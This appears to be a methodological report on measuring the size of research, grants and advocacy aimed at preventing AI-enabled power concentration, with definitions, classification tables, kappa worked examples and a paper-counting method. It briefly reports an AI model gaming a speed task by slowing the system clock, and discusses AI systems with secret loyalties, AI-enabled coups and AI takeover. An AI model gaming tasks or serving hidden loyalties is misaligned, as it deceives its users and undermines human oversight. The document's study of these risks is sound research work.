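# Measuring research, funding and advocacy devoted to AI power concentration

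## What is being counted and why

AI power concentration is the possibility that advanced AI will let one person or a small group gain lasting control over most other people. They might do this through a coup, through economic dominance, or by making an existing regime impossible to remove. A small community of researchers, funders and campaigners works on preventing this. Anyone deciding where to put a grant or a career will want to know how small that community is and how much work is being done.

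Nobody has a complete count of the people working on AI power concentration. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number at a few dozen, not all of them full time. A 2026 post with the same title, by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, puts the full-time number at perhaps a dozen. The figures are compatible, since the first includes part-time work. But neither source names the people it counts, and their lists of organisations have only one entry in common, the Oxford research group Forethought.

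This work is hard to count partly because records are thin. Some of the money is private, as 80,000 Hours notes, and many of the people split their time between this and other work. The larger difficulty is that people disagree about what the problem is. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, reports in her companion note, *New 80k problem profile*, that no consensus exists yet. Some people mostly fear a single ruler or a very small group, while others also fear unchecked power in the hands of hundreds or thousands. Some regard a takeover by AI systems themselves as a form of power concentration. Including AI takeover could by itself multiply a headcount by roughly 10 to 100, because 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on keeping AI aligned and under control, compared with tens on power concentration.

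### Five terms

AI power concentration is the broadest of the terms, and it can happen without soldiers. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with a fictional company, Apex AI, which is the first to automate AI research. Apex takes three of the nine seats on a government council that directs all American AI development, and it also supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035, its executives and those of a second firm control the analysis behind every major decision, so they don't need to seize the council outright, though they could.

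In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes a state or another powerful institution, using AI in place of the human supporters earlier plotters needed. Coups have always been hard because soldiers can refuse orders and officials can stall. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a hypothetical military that buys AI-controlled robots during a stand-off with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. The report also covers secret loyalties, which are hidden goals that make a system serve one person while appearing to serve everybody, and the danger that a few insiders keep the strongest systems for themselves.

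In authoritarian entrenchment, rulers who already hold office use AI to make their rule harder to contest or end. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* gives the example of leaders, elected or not, who subdue the opposition with better surveillance and policing. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe a less visible change. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and loyal AI systems could end that dependence. Entrenchment can be hard to distinguish from a coup. A president who strips the courts of power over several years might fit either category, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the line between backsliding and an executive coup is "blurry and political".

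Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which someone asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, and the model slowed the computer's clock so that the program only looked faster. Fixing misalignment would not remove the risk of a coup, because a plotter needs an AI that reliably does what its operator wants. Forethought holds that the danger exists whether or not developers learn to align their systems. If developers fail to align an AI and don't notice, it might help a plotter win power and later take that power for itself.

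Misuse means using AI to cause serious harm, for instance when someone with no training gets a chatbot's help in building a biological weapon. In ordinary English, using AI to seize a country is also misuse, and Forethought recommends "rules against AI misuse" as a protection against coups. Counting the two separately is a convention that keeps a grant for pandemic defence out of the total for coups, but a database search for "misuse" will return both.

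Work on one of these problems can help with another or make it worse. Alignment audits, which check a model for hidden objectives, make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with its objectives, so 80,000 Hours counts them as helping to prevent both power concentration and AI takeover. Restricting dangerous capabilities to a single actor would reduce the risk of bioweapons but concentrate power. Anyone measuring this funding therefore cannot assume that general spending on AI safety also helps prevent coups.

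### A short record

The first grant call devoted to AI power concentration was *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, unless one counts the European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* for fellowships on AI and market power. The European call closed on 8 July 2024, and the Institute's set review rounds for 30 July and 31 October 2024. Forethought published its report on AI-enabled coups on 15 April 2025. The longer 80,000 Hours profile followed that year, and as of September 2025 its author knew of only one public round of grants on the problem. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, listed twelve priority areas and offered typical grants larger than those the Future of Life Institute had planned. Astralis Foundation's *Middle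 Powers and Transformative AI*, with a deadline of 23 October 2026, sought work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make the arrival of advanced AI safe. Longview also aims to spread influence over AI among more democracies, so people might disagree about whether to count the Astralis call.

Because the record is so short, it will go out of date quickly. The 80,000 Hours figures describe the field before Longview offered to fund new teams and organisations, so a reader at the end of 2026 should treat them as a baseline.

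### Why people ask how neglected a problem is

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives. The idea is that the first people to work on a problem can take the most useful tasks, which leaves less useful ones for those who join later (a later section puts this into a formula). 80,000 Hours treats the case for working on a problem as the product of its scale, neglectedness and solvability, so a trivial problem that nobody works on still scores badly. For example, it steers people towards pandemics over climate change partly because philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on preventing pandemics and $6–10 billion on climate change, and partly because it thinks an engineered pandemic could do more lasting damage.

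Funders also want the figure for a practical reason. The Future of Life Institute said that its initial goal, alongside finding projects to fund, was "to understand who is working on this problem" and how. A call for proposals works as a rough census because it attracts people whom a search of published papers would miss. A Longview programme officer, announcing the 2026 call in *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, gave the neglect of the problem as a reason for funding work on it. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, commented under Hadshar's note that by 2027 ten times as many people should be usefully working on the risk. The size of that target depends on the current count. Ten times a dozen is 120 people, while ten times a few dozen is several hundred, which would require a very different budget for training and salaries.

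For job-seekers, a low count is weaker evidence of a good opening than it looks. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but still advises most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, because the field has few jobs and badly executed plans could backfire. The headcount could also be small because capable people looked at the problem and found little they could do. The 80,000 Hours profile leaves that possibility open, saying it is hard to tell how tractable the problem is because so few people have tried anything.

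Nearly everyone who has published a statement that the field is tiny wants it to grow, whether as a career adviser, a funder or a researcher with a group to promote. These people are best placed to know, and nothing suggests that they are wrong, but they are not independent sources. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, co-wrote the Forethought report and gave feedback on drafts of the framework by Stead and Hobbs, who also write that relatively few organisations work on the risk. Much of the agreement among these three publications may come from one person's knowledge of the field.

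### Papers, money, people and campaigns

Work on the problem leaves four kinds of trace that a counter can add up.

| Unit | What counts as one | Kind of measure | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | A report, article or preprint | Output | A short post weighs as much as a long report |
| Money | A dollar awarded or spent in a stated year | Input | Announced maximums differ from awards, and private grants stay out of sight |
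| People | A full-time equivalent: one person's full working time, or the same amount spread over several people | Input | Being interested in the problem can pass for working on it |
| Campaigns | An organised attempt to change a law, a government purchasing rule or a company policy | Mostly output | Meetings are easy to hold and easy to count |

Inputs are the resources that go into the work, and outputs are what the workers produce. Effects are the resulting changes in the world, in this case a lower chance that a few people gain lasting control. A project funded by the Future of Life Institute illustrates the difference. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law & AI set out to write a framework for American agencies on when national security should weigh in antitrust cases about AI. The grant and the staff time it pays for are inputs, and the framework is an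 output. The framework has an effect only if an agency decides a case differently because of it. Even then, someone has to argue that the case had a bearing on extreme concentration rather than just ordinary competition between firms.

The same project can thus appear under money, people and papers, and anyone who adds the three together counts it three times.

Funders care about effects, but for now these can barely be observed. Longview Philanthropy tells applicants that they "should not merely aim to marginally advance the literature or have meetings", and asks each for a theory of change, a believable account of how the work would help people understand the risk or reduce it. This is a sensible request, but the answer is an argument about future effects and doesn't measure past ones.

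Work meant to reduce the risk of power concentration can also increase it. An 80,000 Hours profile points out that tighter government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a chief executive to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A campaign for such oversight would add one to a count of campaigns whether it reduced the risk or increased it. The profile also warns that detailed published accounts of how a takeover might work could give ideas to people who want one. Researchers who heed this warning will keep some of their work private, so a search for papers will understate what they have done. Totals of inputs or outputs therefore measure effort but don't show how much safer anyone is as a result.

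### Measuring the power itself

How concentrated power already is is a separate question, measured with different tools. The fullest design so far is the AI Power Disparity Index, a 2025 academic proposal for a composite measure of who holds power over whom in AI. It compares four groups in pairs: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. For each pair, analysts would record the resources one side can use against the other (such as data or money), how it uses them, which of the other side's actions it can influence, and how strongly. They would also record what each side loses when power is exercised. The designers do not want the index to fall to zero, because they think a government should have more power to regulate than a company has. They have set out the concept but left the choice of indicators to rounds of consultation with experts, so the index has not yet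 produced any measurements.

An index of this kind measures how concentrated power is, which can change independently of the number of grants or researchers devoted to the problem. Funding could triple in a year when power also became more concentrated. A finished index might help to judge the scale of the problem, the part of the 80,000 Hours reasoning that a count of effort cannot inform. It would still be a rough guide, because it would include everyday imbalances, such as companies hiring researchers away from universities, that fall far short of lasting control over most of humanity.

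One project is relevant to both kinds of measurement. The Future of Life Institute chose to fund a risk index of how AI enables power concentration under every type of government, including mature democracies. The grant belongs in a count of money spent on the problem, and the index's eventual results will be evidence about the problem itself.

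## Deciding which work belongs in the count

The choice of which work to include changes the total more than any later step. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scores how fully 684 American federal documents on AI, some enacted and some only proposed, cover 24 risks. Twenty-one documents mention "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Only one covers it well, which under the scoring rules means that it describes concrete governance measures, usually over a paragraph or more. Including the 130 documents that mention disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale raises the total to between 130 and 151, depending on how many mention both risks. The same archive can therefore yield a count of 1, 21 or at least 130, whereas a search that missed half the relevant documents would put the total out by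 only a factor of two.

A language model assigned these scores, after the researchers compared several models with human experts on six documents, so some scores are probably wrong. But even if three documents deserved the top score instead of one, the loose count would still be seven times the strict one. The ratio also varies by risk, so a standard discount can't convert loose counts into strict ones. For "competitive dynamics" (races to build AI at the expense of safety), 251 documents mention the risk and 41 cover it well, a ratio of about six to one.

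### A test in three parts

Stead and Hobbs define power, after the sociologist Max Weber, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three parts:

1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power.
2. That power severely disempowers a majority of people.
3. The result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

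They list several routes under each part. An actor might acquire power through better access to AI models or chips, or by combining AI with something it already has, such as a security service. The majority might lose out through politics, the economy, force, or someone else's control over what they can find out. Entrenchment might come from a growing lead in AI, from a society's dependence on AI systems, or from rulers no longer needing people's labour or military service.

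The definition describes scenarios, but the items to be counted are papers and grants. The simplest way to adapt it is to include work on any one of the three parts, provided the work connects that part to the other two. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. A market study with the same figures would cover only the first part. To be counted, it would also have to argue that this dominance could disempower most people and last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about catastrophe in general: showing concentration isn't enough, and an account must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

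Read literally, the second part would exclude much of the work on coups, because a coup in one country doesn't disempower a majority of humanity. 80,000 Hours accepts that seizing one government would not automatically amount to extreme concentration, since no government today makes all the important decisions. But it regards such a seizure as a possible step towards that outcome, or as the last step if power were already very concentrated. A count should therefore include work on these steps. Otherwise it might leave out Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, which clearly belongs in it.

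The two grant calls differ in which work they include. The Future of Life Institute's call covered a wide range of outcomes. It described power as control over resources, public attention or political authority, and the dangers it listed included corporate monopolies and superintelligent AI that no human controls. The institute invited work on income redistribution and on new ways to find out what the public wants. It was stricter about the role of AI, and discouraged projects that only reinforced existing checks on concentration without addressing problems that AI creates.

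Longview Philanthropy did roughly the reverse. It wanted "targeted" proposals that dealt with a specific mechanism by which AI could bring about extreme concentration, or with a defence against it. It considered general AI safety, existing inequality and general technology policy too broad. But the defences didn't have to be specific to AI, because many checks and balances work whether or not the threat involves AI. A project to stop presidents from dismissing judges, justified by the prospect of an AI-enabled coup, could have fitted Longview's call but probably not the Institute's. Longview's treatment of defences is better for a census, because a court can block an AI-enabled coup without mentioning AI.

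### Three categories and three totals

A single yes-or-no boundary hides too much, so a counter should sort the work into three categories.

*Dedicated work* has the stated purpose of understanding or reducing AI power concentration. *Dual-purpose work* has another main purpose but also reduces this risk, as when a company audits its models for hidden objectives of any kind. *Wider work* deals with AI and democracy, surveillance, competition or digital rights, but doesn't specifically address extreme concentration. The count should give one total for dedicated work, a second that adds dual-purpose work, and a third that also adds wider work. Readers who think the broadest total includes too much can then use a narrower one without redoing the count.

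The boundary between dual-purpose and wider work needs a rule, because almost anything that strengthens a democracy might help a little. Longview names three mechanisms that can serve as one:

- AI replaces the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs, or helps to capture the institutions that check him.
- A few people get exclusive access to the strongest systems.
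- AI systems are loyal to one person or group, openly or secretly.

Work is dual-purpose if its results, as they stand, would obstruct at least one of these. Otherwise it is wider work or falls outside the count. Work in the outermost category must also involve AI. As 80,000 Hours observes, much of what governments, courts and civil society do helps to limit power in general, and a count that included all of it would not measure work related to AI.

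### Sorting Longview's twelve areas

Longview says that most of its twelve priority areas already have active research communities, and few of those communities formed around power concentration. The defaults below apply to work found outside the call. A project that meets the "targeted" criterion counts as dedicated, whichever area it comes from.

| Priority area | Default | When to change the default |
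|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | Dedicated | Wider, if it concerns AI and democracy in general |
| Situation monitoring | Dual-purpose | Dedicated, if it watches for signs of a power grab |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Dual-purpose | Dedicated, if the threat is loyalty to a person or group |
| Company policies against extreme power concentration | Dedicated | Rarely |
| Law-following AI | Dual-purpose | Dedicated, if the aim is to stop unlawful seizures of power |
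| Oversight of AI in government | Dual-purpose | Wider, if it concerns fairness or the quality of services |
| Preventing misuse of autonomous weapons | Dual-purpose | Outside the count, if it concerns terrorists or escalation |
| Protection against mass surveillance | Wider | Dual-purpose, if it shields people who can check a ruler |
| Political economy | Wider | Dual-purpose, if it studies citizens' loss of leverage over the state |
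| AI tools for citizens | Wider | Dedicated, if the aim is to help people resist a takeover |
| Computing capacity in democracies | Wider | Dedicated, if it studies how location affects concentration |
| Field-building | Dedicated | Outside the count, if it trains people for AI safety generally |

Work on law-following AI is hard to classify because its benefits are so general. An AI agent that obeys the law should refuse to commit fraud for a salesman and refuse to arrest legislators for a president. The second refusal restores a check that is lost when machines replace officials, so the work counts as dual-purpose regardless of why it was done. It is less clear how much the work helps, because obeying the law doesn't protect against an order that would concentrate power but is lawful domestically, a case Longview raises.

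On autonomous weapons, Longview is mostly interested in future systems that would leave fewer and fewer people in command. It distinguishes this from current debates about meaningful human control, humanitarian law, crisis escalation and weapons reaching non-state groups. Some work in those debates is still relevant to the count. Campaigning for a treaty that requires a human decision behind every use of force is dual-purpose, because the treaty would also preserve a human who could refuse. Work to keep drones away from terrorists doesn't have that added benefit, so it belongs under misuse.

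Surveillance work would dominate the narrower totals if a counter included it by default. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) looks for authoritarian practices both within and beyond formally authoritarian regimes. That scope makes sense for studying repression, but such a definition can cover a local police force's cameras as well as a dictator's. Most surveillance work concerns present harms and belongs in the wider category. A proposed law against using AI to monitor judges and legislators belongs in the narrower totals because it would protect people who can stop a ruler.

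A careless decision about computing capacity would distort a money total more than any other. 80,000 Hours lists data centres in democracies other than the United States among the measures that could spread power over AI. But companies usually build data centres to win customers, and a data centre's location doesn't determine who controls it. Stead and Hobbs note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A new European site run by one of them would leave control with the same companies. Construction costs should therefore stay out of all three totals. Longview's examples in this area are research and analysis, which a counter can classify like any other paper.

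### Purpose, shares and labels

The categories leave several choices open. Aid statisticians have already settled similar ones in measuring how much foreign aid is for the climate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has donors give each project one of three scores. Climate is a "principal" objective if it is fundamental to the project's design or motivation, "significant" if the documents state it but it is not the main reason for the project, and otherwise "not targeted".

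The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) bases scores on a project's stated purpose. In its example, a project to help a health system treat diseases carried by water and insects qualifies as climate adaptation if the designers wanted to prepare for more disease as the climate changes, but not if the documents make no reference to climate change.

Work is easier to classify by its stated purpose than by its likely effects, because two coders can check the purpose against the same text, while judging effects takes much more knowledge. For example, tighter information security at an AI company concentrates power somewhat by slowing the spread of the company's capabilities, but it also makes it harder for insiders to plant secret loyalties. 80,000 Hours expects the net effect to be good, but a coder could reasonably disagree.

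Stated purpose can mislead because people choose their words for an audience. Applicants have a strong incentive to borrow a funder's vocabulary, which could make general work look dedicated. But 80,000 Hours advises people in this field to use less adversarial language, which could make a dedicated project look like general work on transparency. A workable compromise is to use stated purpose to identify dedicated work and the three mechanisms to identify dual-purpose work. Counters would then have to guess at effects only for the dual-purpose category, and only through those three mechanisms.

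Anyone counting money must also decide whether to count a dual-purpose grant in full or in part. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024) shows that practice varies widely. Among the 20 members of the OECD's aid committee that mainly use fixed percentages, all but Switzerland count a project in full if climate is its principal objective. If climate is a secondary objective, most count between 30% and 50% of the project, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia count it in full. A $1 million project with climate as a secondary objective would therefore add $300,000 to Canada's climate total and $1 million to Poland's.

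Donors that estimate the share project by project tend to get lower figures than the usual fixed rates. At France's development agency, the most common shares for projects with a secondary climate objective were 22% and 23%, and in Finland they were 10% and 20%. The fixed rates may therefore be too high, although climate shares may not carry over to AI.

A reasonable rule for AI power concentration is to count dedicated grants in full and dual-purpose grants by the share of their budgets that goes to the topic. Where a budget doesn't show that share, the count can use a range of 20% to 50%. Wider work should get no partial credit and appear only in the broadest total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder has made $2 million in dedicated grants and $10 million in dual-purpose grants whose budgets don't show the share. The rule gives a total of $4 million to $7 million, compared with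 $2 million if dual-purpose grants are excluded and $12 million if they count in full. The 20% to 50% range is a convention, so anyone who uses it should also publish the unweighted amounts.

Labels need similar care, because a classification can split work on AI power concentration across categories. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a language model to put each paper into exactly one category. It grouped power-seeking by AI models with deception, and misuse of AI for surveillance with attacks on AI systems and the theft of models. A paper about a regime that uses secretly loyal AI to watch its opponents could end up in either category, so a reader looking for power concentration would have to search both. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classifies 69,290 papers, puts surveillance and the unjust distribution of benefits under AI ethics, and misuse and loss of control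 under AI safety, so work on AI power concentration could belong under both.

The OECD's system allows one project to have several objectives but requires the shares assigned to different sectors to add up to 100%. The same approach works here, so an item can have several topic labels but only one of the three categories, and no dollar counts more than once.

### Measuring how far coders agree

Two people should classify at least a sample of the items separately. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. In the invented figures below, two coders have each read the same 100 abstracts and decided whether each one describes dedicated work.

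| Invented data | B: dedicated | B: not dedicated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dedicated | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A: not dedicated | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The coders agree on 12 + 75 = 87 abstracts, so observed agreement is 0.87. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the rates at which each coder uses a label. Both would choose "dedicated" 0.20 × 0.17 = 0.034 of the time, and both would choose "not dedicated" 0.80 × 0.83 = 0.664 of the time, which makes 0.698 together. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

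κ = (0.87 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698) = 0.172 / 0.302 ≈ 0.57

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Most of the 87% agreement comes from abstracts that are obviously irrelevant. The total is much less certain than that percentage suggests, because 12 abstracts count as dedicated if both coders must label them that way, and 25 if one coder is enough.

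Real coders do about as well as this invented pair. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had people and a language model judge whether passages from large companies' documents acknowledged a risk from AI. Kappa ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of humans, and from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human. A passage could have several labels for specific risks, so agreement on those was measured with Jaccard similarity, the number of labels both coders used divided by the number that at least one of them used. The model again agreed with humans at least as well as humans agreed with each other, with averages of 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and humans and 0.48 to 0.64 between humans.

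These results justify using a model for the first pass through a large collection if people check its work, as Saeri and colleagues did for every company and risk. Having two models check each other is a much weaker safeguard. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) used two language models as coders and acknowledges that their agreement shows consistency but doesn't establish validity. Both models had probably seen a disproportionate amount of writing about AI safety in training. In a count of work on AI power concentration, a similar bias might lead both models to find the risk in ordinary articles about technology companies.

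Coders should calculate kappa before discussing their disagreements, as in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), because discussion would push the figure towards 1. Some items will stay in dispute. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which used three human coders, settled such cases in favour of the more cautious reading. The equivalent here is to move a disputed item one category outwards, from dedicated to dual-purpose or from dual-purpose to wider.

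### Two subjects that split coders

Much of the disagreement over what to count will come from gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's work, and that this incentive weakens as AI replaces that work. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. The loss of influence could be permanent.

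This scenario meets the second and third conditions of the three-part test but fails the first, because it doesn't require a small group to acquire anything. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Kulveit and colleagues themselves distinguish their concern, that power might pass to AI systems, from the more familiar one that it might pass to a few people. These are good reasons to exclude the subject from the dedicated total.

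The case for including work on gradual disempowerment is that its causes and many of its remedies overlap with those of power concentration. 80,000 Hours points out that the forces that could disempower all humans could also disempower all but a few, and it refers readers to the gradual disempowerment literature for ideas about what to do. The best default is to classify this work as dual-purpose, since work on keeping people necessary to the state obstructs the first of Longview's mechanisms. A paper counts as dedicated if it is about a few people ending up in charge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, but whoever does the count needn't settle that question, because work on a threat still counts if the threat turns out to be unrealistic.

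A written rule of this kind noticeably changes kappa. Suppose that six of the eight abstracts that only coder A called dedicated were about gradual disempowerment. If both coders treat these six as dual-purpose, observed agreement rises to 0.93 and kappa to about 0.73, while the number of abstracts that at least one coder calls dedicated falls from 25 to 19. Better agreement doesn't prove that the rule is right, so the six abstracts should carry a flag that lets readers add them back to the count.

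Competition policy divides people along political lines as well. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in its report *Artificial Power* that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in those companies' hands. On that view, an antitrust case against a cloud provider is central to the problem, and leaving it out defines the field to suit people who worry about more distant dangers. This objection has some merit, since control over chips and computing is one of the routes to power that Stead and Hobbs list, and a merger that gave one firm sole access to the strongest models would matter under any definition.

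Most competition policy deals with prices and market access, which are much smaller stakes than lasting control over most people. No company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours, so even a dominant firm is a long way from that kind of control. Competition work should therefore be classed as "wider" by default. It should be classed as "dual-purpose" if it would stop one group from getting exclusive access to the most capable AI, and as "dedicated" if its stated aim is to prevent lasting control.

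### A coding sheet

Each coder fills in one sheet per item, answering the questions in order and stopping at the first category that fits. The last column shows the answers for *Gradual Disempowerment*.

| Step | Question | Entry | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the item, and which passage states its purpose? | Title, year, quotation | *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025, abstract |
| 2 | Does AI drive the problem or form part of the remedy? | If no, outside the count | Yes |
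| 3 | Is the stated purpose to understand or prevent lasting control by a few people, or a step towards it such as a coup? | If yes, dedicated | No, the concern is humanity's loss of influence |
| 4 | Would the results, unaltered, obstruct the replacement of people whose cooperation rulers need, the capture of institutions, exclusive access, or loyalty to one person or group? | If yes, dual-purpose, naming which | Yes, replacement of people |
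| 5 | Does it concern democracy, surveillance, competition or digital rights? | If yes, wider; if no, outside the count | Not reached |
| 6 | Does it involve a disputed subject? | Flag gradual disempowerment, competition policy or AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
| 7 | Which topics does it cover? | As many labels as apply | Economy, culture, states |
| 8 | If it is a grant, what share counts? | Dedicated 100%; dual-purpose the budgeted share, or 20–50%; wider 0%, with the full amount in the broadest total | Not a grant |
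| 9 | What did each coder decide before discussion, and what was the final category? | Both first answers, the final answer and the reason for any change | A: dedicated; B: dual-purpose; final: dual-purpose, under the rule on gradual disempowerment (invented) |

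## Counting papers

Once the categories are settled, a researcher searches databases for papers. The results will include some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones, so the researcher has to correct the total for both. Counting takes six steps: choosing the databases, writing the query, removing duplicates, labeling a sample, correcting the total and reporting a range.

### Where to search

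In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to collect every published framework that classifies AI risks. They searched Scopus, a large index of academic journals, and seven preprint servers, which host papers not yet published in a journal. The search returned about 13,000 records, of which 21 were suitable. The team found 13 more documents by following citations, and experts suggested another nine. This first round therefore produced 43 documents, and a careful search of eight databases had found just under half of them.

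A search for work on AI power concentration will probably do worse, because so much of that work is reports and forum posts. The search should cover an academic index, the preprint servers that computer scientists and lawyers use, the websites of organisations known to work on the problem, and forums such as LessWrong. The websites matter even for technical papers. OpenAlex, a free index of research, contained nothing from the AI company Anthropic, so *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* collected the company's papers from its website.

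### Writing the query

Slattery and colleagues kept any English-language record whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term from each of three groups: one for AI, one for frameworks and reviews, and one for risk. A query for AI power concentration needs only two groups, one for AI and one for gaining or entrenching power. Terms for the second group are hard to choose because the obvious words have other meanings.

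Keyword searches return unrelated papers because the search terms have other meanings. "Power" can mean electricity, computing capacity or, in statistics, the chance of detecting a real effect. Chemists measure concentrations, and machine-learning theorists prove "concentration inequalities". "Coup" is an everyday word in French, and a search for coup* (the asterisk stands for any ending) also returns "couple" and "coupon". *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) has a category called "power-seeking tendencies", which covers AI systems that seek power but not people who do.

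Relevant papers can also use none of these words. A paper on whether military robots should refuse illegal orders, or on detecting a model's hidden loyalty to its developer, might never mention power, coups or concentration. More generally, Slattery and colleagues note that writers on AI risk use the same name for different dangers and different names for the same danger. Their example is "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking its training data or to citizens' freedom from government surveillance.

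Whole phrases work better than single words. A reasonable first query for dedicated work would be:

```
("artificial intelligence" OR "advanced AI" OR AGI OR "language model*")
AND
("concentration of power" OR "power concentration" OR "power grab*"
 OR "AI-enabled coup*" OR "coup d'état" OR "secret loyalt*"
 OR "authoritarian*" OR "autocra*")
```

Whoever does the count should run each phrase separately, read the first 20 or 30 hits, and drop any phrase that returns almost nothing relevant. "Authoritarian*" is a borderline case. It will return a lot of research on present-day surveillance, most of which belongs in the wider category, but without it the query would miss papers that discuss entrenched regimes and use none of the other phrases.

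Dual-purpose work needs its own query, with terms such as "hidden objective", "alignment audit" and "law-following AI". Adding these to the first query would make the later correction unreliable, because a search finds one kind of work more easily than the other. A search for "backdoor", for instance, would return some papers on secret loyalties along with many on ordinary computer security.

### Removing duplicates

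One piece of work can appear as a preprint, a conference paper, a journal article and a forum post. *The AI Risk Repository* came out as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Patterns* in 2026, so a count covering both years could include it twice.

Titles alone don't reliably show whether two records are the same work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, failed to retrieve the full text of 45 papers from one conference because their titles had changed substantially between submission and final version. Different works can also share a title, as with the pieces called *Extreme power concentration* published by 80,000 Hours and by a member of EuroSafeAI. It is safer to match on authors and the permanent identifiers that publishers assign, then check similar titles by eye. Each work should count once, in the year it first appeared.

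### Labelling a sample

Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant. To estimate it, the counter draws a random sample of the hits and has two people label them with the coding sheet. The sample must be random because databases usually list the best matches first, so the first 100 hits would overstate the query's precision.

Recall is the share of relevant papers that the query retrieved, and it is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of them all. The usual substitute is a benchmark, a set of relevant papers assembled without using the query. Reference lists, experts' suggestions and organisations' publication pages are good sources. The person counting then checks how many of the benchmark papers the query found.

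Sampling the papers that the query did not return is rarely practical for a subject this small. If 80 relevant papers were mixed in with 50,000 others, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one or two of them, which is too few to estimate how many the query missed.

A benchmark also exposes technical faults. Slattery and colleagues used software that learns from each label and moves the most promising unread abstracts to the front of the queue. They planned to stop after 50 irrelevant abstracts in a row if they had also met three other conditions, one of which was finding four papers they already knew were relevant. One of the four was still several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different ranking model, and both screeners then found the missing paper within two records. Delaney and colleagues noticed a similar problem only after a version of their study was public, and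 had to replace it because a fault in their code had excluded relevant papers.

### Correcting the total

All the figures in this example are invented. A query returns 400 hits after the removal of duplicates. Precision is 30%, so 400 × 0.3 = 120 of the hits are relevant. Recall is 60%, which means that these 120 papers are 60% of all the relevant papers that exist. The total is therefore:

relevant papers = hits × precision / recall = 400 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 200

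The query returned twice as many hits as there are relevant papers, and still missed 80 of them. The result depends heavily on recall:

| Recall (invented) | Implied number of relevant papers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 120 |
| 80% | 150 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 50% | 240 |
| 40% | 300 |
| 30% | 400 |

Errors in estimating recall matter most at the bottom of the table, where recall is lowest. If the counter assumes 40% recall but the true figure is 30%, the estimate is 100 papers too low. A ten-point error between 90% and 100% changes the estimate by only 13 papers.

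Both rates come from samples, so the total needs a margin of error. Suppose that the counter labelled 100 hits and found 30 relevant, and that the query had retrieved 30 of 50 benchmark papers. A standard approximation for the relative error of the total is

√[(1 − 0.3)/30 + (1 − 0.6)/30] = √0.0367 ≈ 0.19

where each 30 is the number of successes in that sample. Multiplying and dividing 200 by e^(1.96 × 0.19), which is about 1.46, gives a 95% range of roughly 140 to 290 papers.

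With only 400 hits, labeling every one makes more sense. The first term under the square root then disappears, and the range narrows to about 160 to 250. The counter also gets a list of 140 named papers, made up of the 120 relevant hits and the 20 benchmark papers that the query missed. This list is the firmest result because anyone can dispute an entry on it, whereas the other 60 papers are only inferred.

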